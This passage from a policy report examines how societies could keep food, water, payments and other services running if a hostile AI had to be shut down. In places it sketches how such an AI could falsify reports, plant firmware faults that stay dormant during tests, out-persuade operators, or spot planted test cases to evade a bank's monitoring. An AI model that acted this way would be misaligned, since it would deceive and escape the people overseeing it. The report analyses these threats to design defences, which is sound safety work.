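Medicine is harder to store because there are thousands of products and many expire. Finland requires drug companies to keep several months' supply of many essential medicines. Some patients would remain in danger even with full warehouses, because insulin needs refrigeration for long storage and dialysis patients need electricity, clean water and a trained nurse several times a week.

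Spare transformers matter only if something has destroyed the originals. If people shut down the power in an orderly way, the equipment survives and operators can do a black start, which restarts the grid without outside power. After a nuclear electromagnetic pulse or sabotage, they might need new transformers, which weigh hundreds of tonnes and can take two to four years to arrive. Compatible spares can shorten the wait. In a 2012 trial, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners trucked a specially designed spare from St. Louis to Houston and had it running within a week, but they had truck crews, cranes and roads that were all working normally.

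### Why full silos are not enough

Suppose an AI system runs food distribution for a region of a million people. It predicts what each shop will sell, orders the goods, directs the robots that store each pallet, and assigns loads to drivers. Then the government shuts it down. There may be weeks of food in the warehouses, but the shops run short within days, and the warehouse staff can't find the rice because the only record of which of 40,000 shelves it's on was in the software. Norsk Hydro's plant in Pennsylvania had similar trouble when it lost access to its orders.

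The remedy is to distribute a simple ration, which takes very little information to plan. A supermarket, by contrast, may sell 30,000 products, and choosing the right mix for each shop takes a lot of information. A million people need 600 tonnes of grain a day, or 24 loads on 25-tonne trucks. If each of 200 schools serves 5,000 people, each school needs three tonnes a day, and a dispatcher can write the whole plan on a few sheets of paper. The food would have almost no variety, but retained capacity measured in calories could stay near 1.

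Somebody must prepare those sheets before the shutdown, keep the grain where workers can load it onto trucks without robots, and know drivers who can find a school without navigation software. The schools would also need printed lists of households to prevent people from collecting twice. For 400,000 households, at 50 to a page, the lists would take 8,000 pages, or 40 for each school, and officials would have to reprint them regularly as people moved. Without rehearsals, the plan may not work when it is needed.

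Rations could be free, but people would still have to buy other things, and shops might close if they could not take money. Cash works as long as people already have it when the cash machines stop. Cards can also work offline. The terminal checks the chip and the PIN, stores the purchase, and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. The customer's account may turn out to be empty, so the bank or the shop has to accept some losses and cap what each card can spend. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the deadline for making offline card payments possible for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel. These payments suit an outage of days much better than one of months, because the unpaid debts keep growing and shops must pay their suppliers.

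A few radio transmitters can reach millions of battery-powered receivers. But an AI that can imitate a minister's voice might broadcast false instructions, so local officials would want a way to verify broadcasts, such as printed code words given to them in advance. Radio with such checks would meet part of the RAND players' need for communications they could trust.

### Farming after a global loss of infrastructure

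If a shutdown outlasted the stockpiles, people would depend on the next harvest. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) modeled corn, rice, soybean and wheat yields after a disaster that destroyed electrical infrastructure around the world. Industrial farms would then lose the machinery, fertilizer and pesticides behind their high yields. The thesis behind that paper, Mörsdorf's *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (2021), predicted that yields would fall by 10% to 30% in the first year and by 34% to 43% once stocks of fertilizer, fuel and other supplies had run out.

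If a region of a million people that normally grows exactly as much food as it eats lost 40% of its harvest, it would be short of 146 days of food that year, or about 88,000 tonnes of grain. That is nearly five times the 30-day reserve, and the shortfall would recur the next year.

The loss would be very uneven. Industrialized regions would suffer most, while Mörsdorf expected Africa to suffer less. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions might withstand global catastrophes, explains that farms that use little fertilizer or pesticide should keep producing about as much as they do today. It also suggests stockpiling critical industrial goods to give people time to find local substitutes.

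These forecasts are too pessimistic for most AI shutdowns because they assume that electrical infrastructure is lost worldwide. In a Class 1 shutdown, the power stays on, and fertilizer plants could keep running if they had manual or simple automatic controls. The forecasts fit a long Class 2 shutdown or a nuclear pulse. They may also be too optimistic, because crops still have to be transported after harvest, and a country that relied on AI to run its farm machinery might lose more than the model predicts.

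A country might try to make food without farms. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) describes one option, protein-rich food from microbes that live on natural gas. Feeding every American this way would take about 6% of the country's current electricity production. A working grid could supply that much, but the study considers such industries very hard to maintain if society has largely collapsed, so they are a poor backup for a shutdown that includes the power stations.

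A country can import food only if another country has a surplus and ships are running. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) modeled production shocks using global data from 2023 on national harvests, reserves and trade. It found that neither larger reserves nor different trading partners would be enough alone to make the global food supply robust. A small country that relies on imports would therefore have to both stockpile food and grow more at home, or persuade its neighbors to prepare as well.

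### Could the shutdown kill more people than the AI?

It could. Vermeer made this point about nuclear pulses, which might do more harm to people's ability to fight back than to the AI. The same danger exists for any shutdown that reaches hospitals and waterworks. Let *p* be the chance that the AI will really cause a catastrophe if nobody acts, *D* the number of people it would kill, *s* the chance that the shutdown stops it, and *C* the number of people the shutdown itself would kill. On average, the shutdown saves lives only if

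p × s × D > C

Suppose that the catastrophe would kill four million people and the shutdown has an even chance of preventing it. If an unprepared country would lose a million people in the shutdown, its leaders should act only if they think the catastrophe is more than 50% likely. If stockpiles and practice would reduce those deaths to 200,000, the threshold falls to 10%. This arithmetic underlies Gruetzemacher's reply to the objection. Preparation saves lives during the shutdown and lets leaders act earlier, on weaker evidence, when fewer copies of the AI may have spread.

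The numbers are invented, and leaders in a real crisis would not know any of them well. If *s* were only 5%, which is easy to believe for one country acting alone given Vermeer's assessment, even the prepared country could not justify a shutdown, because the expected saving could not exceed 200,000 lives. A lower toll might also tempt leaders to act on false alarms, and a defector could try to provoke a false alarm. Preparation can also replace an AI that orders groceries much better than it can replace months of electricity, so the reply is more convincing for Class 1 than for Class 2.

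The stockpiles also limit how long a shutdown can last. A government with 30 days of food that had not found every copy of the AI by day 25 would have to choose between letting people go hungry and turning power and networks back on. It could instead restore only power at first, which Gruetzemacher thinks might be enough to contain the AI. Refrigerators, pumps and mills would work again, but people might have to keep using cash, radio and printed delivery lists for months.

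## Whether a fallback is truly free of AI

A printed delivery list works without AI, but an AI system may have compiled it. If that system had already turned on its users, drivers following the list could deliver food to the wrong schools for weeks. So people who want a fallback free of AI need to specify which of three things they mean.

A fallback can be free of AI in its operation (how it runs), its origin (how people made it) or its information (what it acts on). A fallback that is free of AI in one of these ways may still depend on it in the others.

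| Example | In operation | In origin | In information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 1985 pump that an operator starts after reading a float gauge | yes | yes | yes |
| A 2026 pump with a fixed program that an AI wrote, started in the same way | yes | no | yes |
| The 1985 pump, started when an AI-written report says the tank is low | yes | yes | no |
| The 1985 pump, which an AI system now switches on and off | no | yes | no |

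An AI defector could exploit some of these failures more easily than others. A system that writes the daily report can start falsifying it on the day it defects. To exploit the 2026 pump's program, an AI would have had to plant a fault years earlier, and the fault would have had to go undetected.

### One diesel pump, layer by layer

Suppose the water company keeps a diesel pump in case it loses both its AI defender and its power supply. The company lists the pump as manual equipment because an operator starts the engine with a key and opens a valve by hand, but AI could still have been involved in every layer the pump depends on.

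| Layer | How AI could be involved | What could go wrong | Sense that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller firmware, the built-in program that starts the engine and stops it if it overheats | an AI wrote or revised it | the engine won't start, or runs until it is wrecked | origin |
| Spare parts | an AI designed them | a part doesn't fit or soon breaks | origin |
| Fuel orders | an AI decides when to buy diesel | the fuel tank is empty | operation, after the first tank |
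| Maintenance schedule | an AI decides what needs servicing | nobody has changed the filters | information |
| Manual | an AI wrote or translated it | the steps are in the wrong order | origin |
| Operator training | an AI tutor taught the course | staff learn to ignore a real alarm | origin |
| Report that tells staff to start the pump | an AI reads the sensors and writes it | nobody starts the pump | information |

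As the fuel row shows, a fallback may work without AI for only a limited time. If the pump's engine burns 20 liters an hour and its tank holds 2,000, the pump can run without AI for 100 hours, or about four days. After that it needs a fuel delivery, which an AI system may control.

Staff can deal with most of these rows cheaply by measuring the fuel with a dipstick, changing the filters on fixed dates, and fitting each spare part once to see that it works. The report staff rely on to know when to start the pump matters most, because even a working pump is useless if nobody starts it. The company could paint a scale on the outside of the water tank, connect a pointer to a float inside, and have an operator start the pump whenever the water is below two meters. The firmware is the hardest to check, because nobody can tell what it will do by looking at it.

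### How quickly code is losing its human origin

Google reported that AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's engineers review this code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

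Both companies sell AI coding tools, and such figures depend heavily on definitions. Anthropic's leaders have put the share of its code written by AI at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90%.

Elsewhere the shares have been lower. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a program to distinguish human code from AI code instead of relying on companies' own claims. The published study found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions, or short blocks of code, that Americans contributed to GitHub, Fortune reported. In a survey, 1,149 technology professionals estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes'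 *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that survey and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

None of these figures covers the companies that write firmware for pumps, and those may well be slower to adopt AI. The figures also describe new code, while a fallback runs a mixture of old and new. If a supplier replaces a fraction *r* of its program each year and AI writes a fraction *a* of the replacements, the AI-written share after *t* years is

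a × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

With *r* at 10% and *a* at 75%, the AI-written share of the code is 31% after five years and 49% after ten. But the program stops being AI-free in origin at the first update that contains any AI-written code.

Human review could catch sabotage in AI-written code, but the code would still come from an AI. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. If the reviewer and the writer are similar models, they may share blind spots, as the studies of correlated errors suggest.

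Companies also increasingly use AI to design chips. Google has used it to arrange the circuits on several generations of its AI processors, and makers of chip-design software sell similar features to other companies. There seems to be no public estimate of how many chips AI has helped to design. A pump controller can run on a chip that is decades old, so a company that wants to avoid AI-designed chips could stock up on old ones while they are still available.

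### Freezing an old version

The simplest way to keep a program entirely human-written is to stop updating it. *Who is using AI to code?* treats functions from 2018 as human-written because capable code-writing AI did not exist then. A utility could apply the same rule by keeping a version of its firmware from that time, the tools that built it, and several spare controllers that can run it.

The drawback is that the old version keeps all its flaws. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within a few weeks, so many that defenders now struggle to patch them fast enough. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in that claim. But if the claim is even partly right, attackers with a similar model can find the same flaws in any program that nobody has patched. A utility that stopped updating all its software to protect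 itself from an AI defector would become an easy target for human criminals.

Leaving software unpatched is least risky on a device that nobody can reach. A pump controller in a locked building, with no network connection, is in little danger from a flaw that an attacker must exploit over a network. Some danger remains, since hostile software has reached isolated networks before. Leaving an email server unpatched would be much riskier, because it has to accept messages from strangers.

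A utility can limit the downsides of freezing software by patching the equipment it uses every day and freezing only the backup. After each change to the main system, staff then have to check that the frozen controller still works with the current sensors and valves. If the frozen program has a dangerous fault, people can write the correction by hand, which is practical for a few thousand lines of code but not for an operating system.

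### Why reading the source code is not enough

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler, itself a program, translates it into an executable, the string of numbers the machine runs. An inspector who reads the source code usually assumes the executable does the same thing.

A program can be sabotaged even if its source code looks clean. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that he had altered in two ways. When it translated Unix's login program, it added a hidden password that would let him in. When it translated a new version of itself, it added both alterations again. Thompson could then delete every trace of them from the source code. Anybody who read the source code for the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but translating it with the altered compiler would reproduce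 the sabotage.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use code from somebody they don't trust. Even if people wrote every line of the pump's firmware, an AI system that had altered their compiler could have added code to it. The compiler was only Thompson's example, and he expected sabotage to be harder to find at lower levels and almost impossible to find in microcode, the instructions inside a processor.

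Twenty-five years later, Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how a second compiler can expose such sabotage. In the simplest case, a company has a compiler A that supposedly came from translating its own source code with an identical copy of itself. To check it, the company does the following:

1. It uses an unrelated compiler, T, to translate A's source code. The result, B, contains different numbers from A because T translates differently, but it should behave exactly as A's source code specifies.
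2. It uses B to translate A's source code again. Call the result C.
3. It compares C with A, number by number. If A is honest, A and B follow the same instructions, so they should produce identical translations of the same source code. C should therefore match A exactly.

A match means A's executable corresponds to its source code, so reading the source code is worthwhile again. A mismatch may mean sabotage or an innocent difference that somebody has to track down. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a small compiler that had been deliberately sabotaged. The method detected the sabotage.

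The most important assumption is that T does not contain sabotage that would affect the result, though it can be slow or have other faults. For a company worried about AI, a compiler from before 2018 would be a good choice, because two modern compilers might both contain changes by the same AI model. The company also needs a complete record of how its supplier built A. Wheeler found that many organizations could not reproduce their own executables because they had not kept such a record.

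The method doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. If a careful reviewer covers 150 lines an hour, 3,000 lines of pump firmware take 20 hours. An operating system with 30 million lines would take 200,000 hours, or more than a century of one person's working time. The code review and the second compiler also leave the chip unexamined.

### Checking the result instead of the machine

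Election security offers a way to avoid much of this work. Voting machines run complicated software that officials cannot prove correct. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed that officials should not have to. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Rivest (2008), in a paper of the same title, gives the principle as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

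Paper ballots make this possible. Voters mark the paper, a scanner counts it, and officials later compare a random sample of the ballots with the scanner's records. Suppose the scanner reports that one of two candidates won by 52% to 48%. If it reversed the true result by switching votes, it must have misread at least 2% of the ballots. The chance that a sample of *n* ballots contains at least one of these is

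1 − 0.98^n

That is 95% for 150 ballots, whether the election had 100,000 voters or ten million. A misread ballot is a reason to count more ballots, and all of them if necessary. Officials should choose the sample with dice, because a hostile computer could steer them to ballots it had recorded correctly.

Testing the machines is a poor substitute because, as Rivest pointed out, malicious code may behave well if somebody can signal to it that a test is under way. The same problem makes an AI defender's good record hard to interpret. Rivest also doubted that running systems from several vendors side by side would solve it.

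Officials could use a similar method on the household lists for food rations. If the lists wrongly leave out 5% of households, visiting 60 randomly chosen homes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. Officials should choose homes from the street and then look for them on the list, because a sample drawn from the list can't include a household that an AI has deleted.

People can check the diesel pump by measuring and testing the water it delivers, regardless of who wrote its firmware. If the tank covers 400 square meters and its level rises by 15 centimeters in an hour with the outlet closed, the pump is delivering 60,000 liters an hour, whatever the controller's display shows. The chemist can test whether the water is safe.

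But detecting a fault doesn't correct it. Rivest called a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can also recover the right result without rerunning the election, as they can by recounting paper ballots. The pump meets a similar standard only if operators can bypass the controller or have another pump. Checking results is also little help when a mistake can't be undone, such as a leader launching nuclear missiles because of a false warning.

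### People can carry AI's influence

An AI system that cannot control the pump may still be able to persuade the person who operates it. In the best test so far of how well AI persuades people, AI systems beat every group of people they competed against (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The figures below are in points on this 0–100 scale.

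| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved, compared with a neutral chat | Extra shift achieved by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours practicing with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

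The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up.

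Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to protect a water company, because an AI defector might need to mislead an operator for only an hour.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test trained operators. Their participants were paid volunteers who discussed politics with strangers and had at most £1 at stake. Nobody tried to talk them into breaking a safety procedure. An operator has a gauge to look at, a written rule to follow and colleagues she has known for years, any of which might make her much harder to persuade. She might also be frightened, tired and alone at night, which could make her easier to persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0, but this is only weak evidence about professionals.

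A sensible precaution is to limit what an unknown voice can say to operators. In an emergency, they could accept only short instructions in a fixed form, confirm each one with a named colleague, and refuse to discuss it with anyone else. This would deprive an AI of the speed and volume that seem to give it its advantage. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, so operators also need a rule they follow whatever argument they hear, such as starting the pump whenever the gauge is below two meters.

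### Contact with AI is not control by AI

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think that looking for a pure fallback is a waste of money. An AI that corrected the spelling in a pump's manual doesn't control the pump. An AI that wrote the pump's firmware could usefully sabotage it only if the AI was already hostile, had some idea of where the code would be used, and could make the fault appear in the emergency but not before. Engineers might find the fault before then, which could turn people against every AI system of that kind.

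The history of compiler sabotage partly supports the skeptic. Thompson used his altered compiler within his own organization, according to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, and a colleague found it after noticing that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Wheeler calls such sabotage fragile, because ordinary changes to a program can make the hidden code act too early or not at all. But he warns that attackers can compensate by hiding several pieces of code, and that programmers may mistake a misfire for a bug and work around it.

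A hidden fault is most likely to be discovered when many people own the same device. Suppose 1,000 towns have the same pump, and the fault has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming apparent in each pump each year. The chance that it stays hidden in every town for ten years is 0.999^10,000, or less than one in 20,000. If only one town has the pump, that chance is 99%.

The skeptic's argument is therefore strong for simple, common devices that people test often and can operate by hand, such as valves, diesel pumps and generators. It is also strong for analog relays, which have no code to sabotage. A pump controller with no network connection can sense only a few things, such as the time, the temperature and the water level. If staff cut the power and let the water level fall before each test, the controller has little information to distinguish the test from an emergency.

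The argument is much weaker for equipment that receives messages or updates, because an AI defector that can send a new instruction on the day does not need to plan years ahead. It is also weak for large programs, where a fault is easy to hide, and for custom equipment at a single site. It does not apply when an AI system still supplies the information, because a false report requires no preparation. A company with a limited budget should therefore worry about whether AI operates the fallback or supplies its information before worrying about whether AI helped make it.

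### What to check first

The water company could go through its diesel pump in this order:

1. **Run it with all AI off.** Staff disconnect every outside link, put away their phones and run the pump for several days, so that they need at least one fuel delivery.
2. **Find out what would tell them to start it.** If the answer is a screen or a report, they add a gauge that people can read directly and a written rule for acting on it.
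3. **Measure the result by hand.** They time the rise of the water in the tank and test the water with a kit that is not connected to anything.
4. **Bypass the controller.** If operators can start, run and stop the engine without it, sabotage in the firmware can do little harm as long as they disconnect the controller in time.
5. **Try the spare parts.** Each critical part should spend an hour in the running pump before it goes on the shelf.
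6. **Test the manual on a newcomer.** Someone who has never started the pump follows the printed steps exactly, while an experienced operator watches and stops her if a step is dangerous.
7. **Investigate the origin of any software that operators cannot bypass.** The company may need specialists to freeze a version, repeat Wheeler's check and read the source code. For a pump with a manual start, it can probably skip this step and spend the money on a second pump from a different maker.

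## Legal duties to keep services running without AI

No known AI law requires a water company to test its diesel pump this thoroughly. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for stopping AI systems, but very few for how hospitals, banks and utilities should keep running afterward.

### What forty AI rules require

Perez's *The Law of Stop*, a survey of AI governance, examines forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service. Some let an authority order a halt, some oblige a company to carry one out, and some require developers to build in the ability to halt. Only three provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law. Under the EU's act, the companies that use a system control its stop button, and no public authority can order anyone to press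 it.

Only seven of the forty documents contain a binding requirement, partly because of the kinds of documents included. Thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which are voluntary. The seven make up nearly half of the remaining 15.

None of the forty requires anyone to be able to deliver a service without AI. Perez says the same of existing continuity law, which governs how organizations keep operating in an emergency, but he cites only three texts, all American: a data-security rule for health care, reliability standards for the power grid, and a handbook for bank examiners. These cover emergency operations and recovery in general, so an organization might comply by switching to another AI system. His finding is therefore solid for AI law but less certain for continuity law in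 other countries.

### Manual stops, minimum service and offline records

Perez would require makers of AI-controlled physical equipment to fit a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a password or training. His review of 1,213 incidents of AI harm offers some support for this. In 64 cases of physical harm, a stop was feasible but missing. Of these, 51 lacked the technical means to stop the system and 13 the legal authority. These numbers are rough, because two language models did most of the classifying and agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible.

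Even a good stop button works only if somebody presses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

Shutting down an AI system also ends whatever service it was providing. Perez therefore proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the people they serve a defined minimum level of service during an AI-related interruption, such as enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain the water supply. Each sector's rules would set the level. The authority that can order a shutdown would keep its own plan for working without the systems it might have to stop. The sector rules would also have to require that the minimum be achievable with no AI running. Otherwise a bank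 could comply by contracting with a second AI supplier, whose model might have the same fault as the first.

Perez wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records and to test that they can restore them. Individuals would be entitled to copies of their critical medical and financial records in a store that no AI agent can access. He would also delay some irreversible actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. Delays give people a chance to intervene, but they can also be dangerous, so he would allow exceptions.

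### Optional backups in Europe and a pending bill in America

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it does not require a backup that works without AI. Redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, is an optional way to meet the requirement, and a second copy of the same model might count. The article also applies to the AI system rather than the service that depends on it. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

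The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI providers to be able to shut their systems down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the provider earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

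The bill mentions fallbacks once, in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary "shall consider" when writing the detailed rules. That measure would move an operation that depends on the AI to "a backup system or an earlier version" of it. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary could decide not to require the backup, and an older version of the same model would satisfy the wording. The bill does not oblige hospitals or utilities to prepare anything. Providers would have to notify users of a shutdown order as far as practicable, but only after receiving it, so a hospital might get no more warning than Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

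The bill has not become law. As of November 26, 2026, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu of California, wanted it passed before that Congress ended on January 3, 2027. If it didn't pass by then, he or another member would have to reintroduce it.

### What banks already have to do

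Financial regulators have gone further, though without writing rules specifically about AI. In Britain, a bank must identify its important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption it could tolerate. It must list the people, systems and suppliers each service depends on, and show that it can stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage and test their technology and to control risks from outside suppliers. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that both sets of rules cover an AI system that an important service depends on.

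These rules are binding, and an impact tolerance is close to Perez's defined minimum. But they do not require a bank to be able to work without AI. A bank that loses one model and switches to another within its tolerance has complied.

Much depends on which scenarios a bank treats as plausible. After June 2026, a bank could hardly deny that a supplier might withdraw a model within hours, but it could still argue that losing every AI system at once is too unlikely to plan for. Supervisors would probably have to specify that scenario.

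A tolerance measured in hours of downtime also misses an AI that keeps running but gives wrong results. In Shelby's example, a bank uses a model to score loan applications, then starts serving a new group of customers. The scores become less and less accurate, but the model responds to every request on time, so the bank never records a breach. Shelby proposes adding tolerances for correctness, which would set in advance the level of error at which the bank treats the model as failed.

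### Shelby's fallback doctrine

Shelby sorts a firm's AI dependencies by what the firm can do if it loses the AI. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm can adopt another model in time, "degradable" if it can go back to a reduced or non-AI method, and "irreducible" if it can do neither.

Shelby argues that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their answer to AI failure. He would accept this only if the firm has the staff, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practice often enough to stay able to do it. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the dependency as irreducible, whatever the firm records in its register. A bank with an AI customer assistant and a full call center has a real fallback, but it may lose it through a few years of seemingly sensible staff cuts.

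The doctrine is a proposal, and Shelby tried it only on invented examples. It is useful because it gives a supervisor something to inspect besides a document.

### Testing it on payment monitoring

One of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces a fixed set of rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day. The model flags 1,000 of them, and 20 reviewers check 50 each. The bank has kept the old rules as its fallback, but they are cruder and flag 5,000 payments. The bank would need 100 reviewers to check them all, so with 20 it would fall 4,000 cases behind on the first day.

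The bank might still be able to provide a minimum service. If only 800 of the 5,000 flagged payments are above a certain amount, the 20 reviewers can check all of those and let the rest go through. Criminals who learned the limit would keep their payments below it, so the bank could accept this for days but perhaps not for months. A supervisor who wanted to know whether the fallback was real could ask for the following:

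| What to ask for | What would suggest a fictional fallback |
| --- | --- |
| Results from the last full day on the old rules, with the model's output hidden from staff | the bank last ran them before it changed its payment software |
| The names and shifts of the reviewers | they have left, or the plan counts the same people for another emergency |
| Reviewers' scores on old cases with known answers | they have only ever seen cases that the model had already ranked |
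| The minimum service, and how long the bank can accept it | the plan promises normal service with a fifth of the staff it needs |
| The error level at which the bank abandons the model, and who decides | the bank switches only if the model stops responding |
| The source of every list and update that the old rules use | an AI system writes the updates |

To check the error level, the bank could mix known suspicious payments into the stream and count how many the model catches. Shelby recommends this kind of check. It should reveal a model that has become inaccurate, but it is less reliable against a hostile one, which might recognize the planted payments and flag those while letting other suspicious payments through. Having reviewers check a random sample of the payments the model has cleared would be harder to evade.

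This fallback runs without AI, but it isn't manual, because the old rules are software. If the bank suspected that a hostile AI had reached its other computers, it would need a clean copy of the rules that it had kept offline.

### Advice for factories and utilities

Outside finance, governments have mostly given advice about working without AI rather than set rules. In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published guidance on AI in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and to build in fail-safes so that an AI failure does not cause the whole plant to fail. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if it failed. A utility faces no penalty for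 ignoring the guidance, though its regulator or insurer might ask about it.

In autumn 2025, British officials gave simpler advice. They urged companies to keep their plans for responding to a cyberattack on paper and to work out how they would operate without their computers. A hostile AI defender could not alter or delete a paper plan, but the plan helps only if it is current and staff know where it is.

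### The case against a mandate

Keeping people and equipment ready to do work that an AI normally does is expensive, and harder for a small clinic to afford than for a large hospital. A strict rule might also delay the use of AI that saves lives. But voluntary preparation puts careful firms at a disadvantage. A bank that pays for spare reviewers has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers can't tell which bank would still work in an emergency. A rule that covers both banks removes that disadvantage. Lawmakers could limit the expense by starting with services whose loss would kill people within days.

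Britain's financial regulator has declined to write AI-specific rules because the technology changes within months. This is a good argument against a law that prescribes particular equipment or software, but a weaker one against a law that only sets how much water a utility must be able to deliver with its AI switched off. That amount does not depend on which AI the utility uses.

It is harder to prevent firms from complying only on paper. If a regulator asks for a plan, it may get the fictional fallback that Shelby describes. The regulator could instead choose a day at short notice and watch a firm deliver its minimum service without AI, with safeguards in case the test goes wrong. If every failed drill brings a fine, managers will rehearse for the inspector and hide their problems. The regulator might do better to give firms time to fix weaknesses they report themselves, and to penalize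 those that claimed a capacity they didn't have.

Some services are too large to run by hand. Suppose a bank authorizes ten million card payments a day. If each took a person one minute, the bank would need almost 21,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Requiring a manual service would be absurd, but a law could reasonably require one that runs without AI, because a program with fixed rules can approve small payments and refuse stolen cards.

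Other services have no older method to return to. A hospital might use AI to monitor 500 seriously ill patients at home, far more than its nurses could. For a dependency that can't be reduced, Shelby advises planning an exit and, where possible, making the supplier replaceable. But a replaceable supplier doesn't help if the hospital no longer trusts any AI. A regulator could limit how much the hospital depends on AI in the first place. If the hospital could find beds for 60 of these patients at short notice, the regulator might cap enrollment so that no more than 60 would be in immediate danger if the AI stopped.

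## What the fallbacks cost, compared

A regulator deciding which fallbacks to require would want to know what each one costs and how much service it preserves. The cases so far provide better evidence on service than on cost. A blank in the table means there seems to be no usable public figure.

| Function on its fallback | Retained capacity | Time to switch | How long it lasted or could last | What has to be ready |
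| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substations run by hand (Ukraine) | about 1 | 3 to 6 hours | over 2 months | manual breakers, crews who know the sites |
| Restarting a dead grid (Portugal) | | about 12 hours for the transmission grid | | tested black-start plants, a current plan |
| Container shipping (Maersk) | 0.8 | | up to 10 days | an offline copy of the network's directory |
| Aluminum smelting (Norsk Hydro) | about 1 | under a day | 6 to 8 weeks | production controls separate from the office network |
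| Extrusion to order (Norsk Hydro) | 0.7 to 0.8 after a week | | 6 to 8 weeks | recent printed orders |
| Airport check-in (Brussels) | about 0.85, in flights | hours | | spare agents, passenger lists |
| Programming without ChatGPT (Italy) | about 0.94 | | 4 weeks | people who can still code unaided |
| Finding bowel growths without AI | about 0.9 to 1 | | | regular unaided practice |
| Feeding a country from its grain reserve (Finland) | | | 67 days on grain alone | grain, trucks, printed household lists |
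| Choosing military targets without AI | 0.2 to 0.33 with the old staff, 0.01 without (estimates) | | | trained analysts, older software |
| Navigating by the stars | | | | sextants, almanacs, practice at sea |
| Unguided artillery | | | | shells, trucks, spare barrels, crews |

Most of the durations show how long it took people to get their normal systems back, not how long the fallback could have lasted. Only the Finnish figure is an actual limit. Outside help also contributed a lot to the high scores, and the Italian programmers still had other AI tools. The military rows have the most blanks, which is unfortunate because those fallbacks may be the most expensive.

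### Three kinds of cost

Fallbacks have three kinds of cost. An organization pays for staff, parts and practice every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. It loses output while the fallback is running. It also gives up the gain it would get each year from integrating AI as fully as it could.

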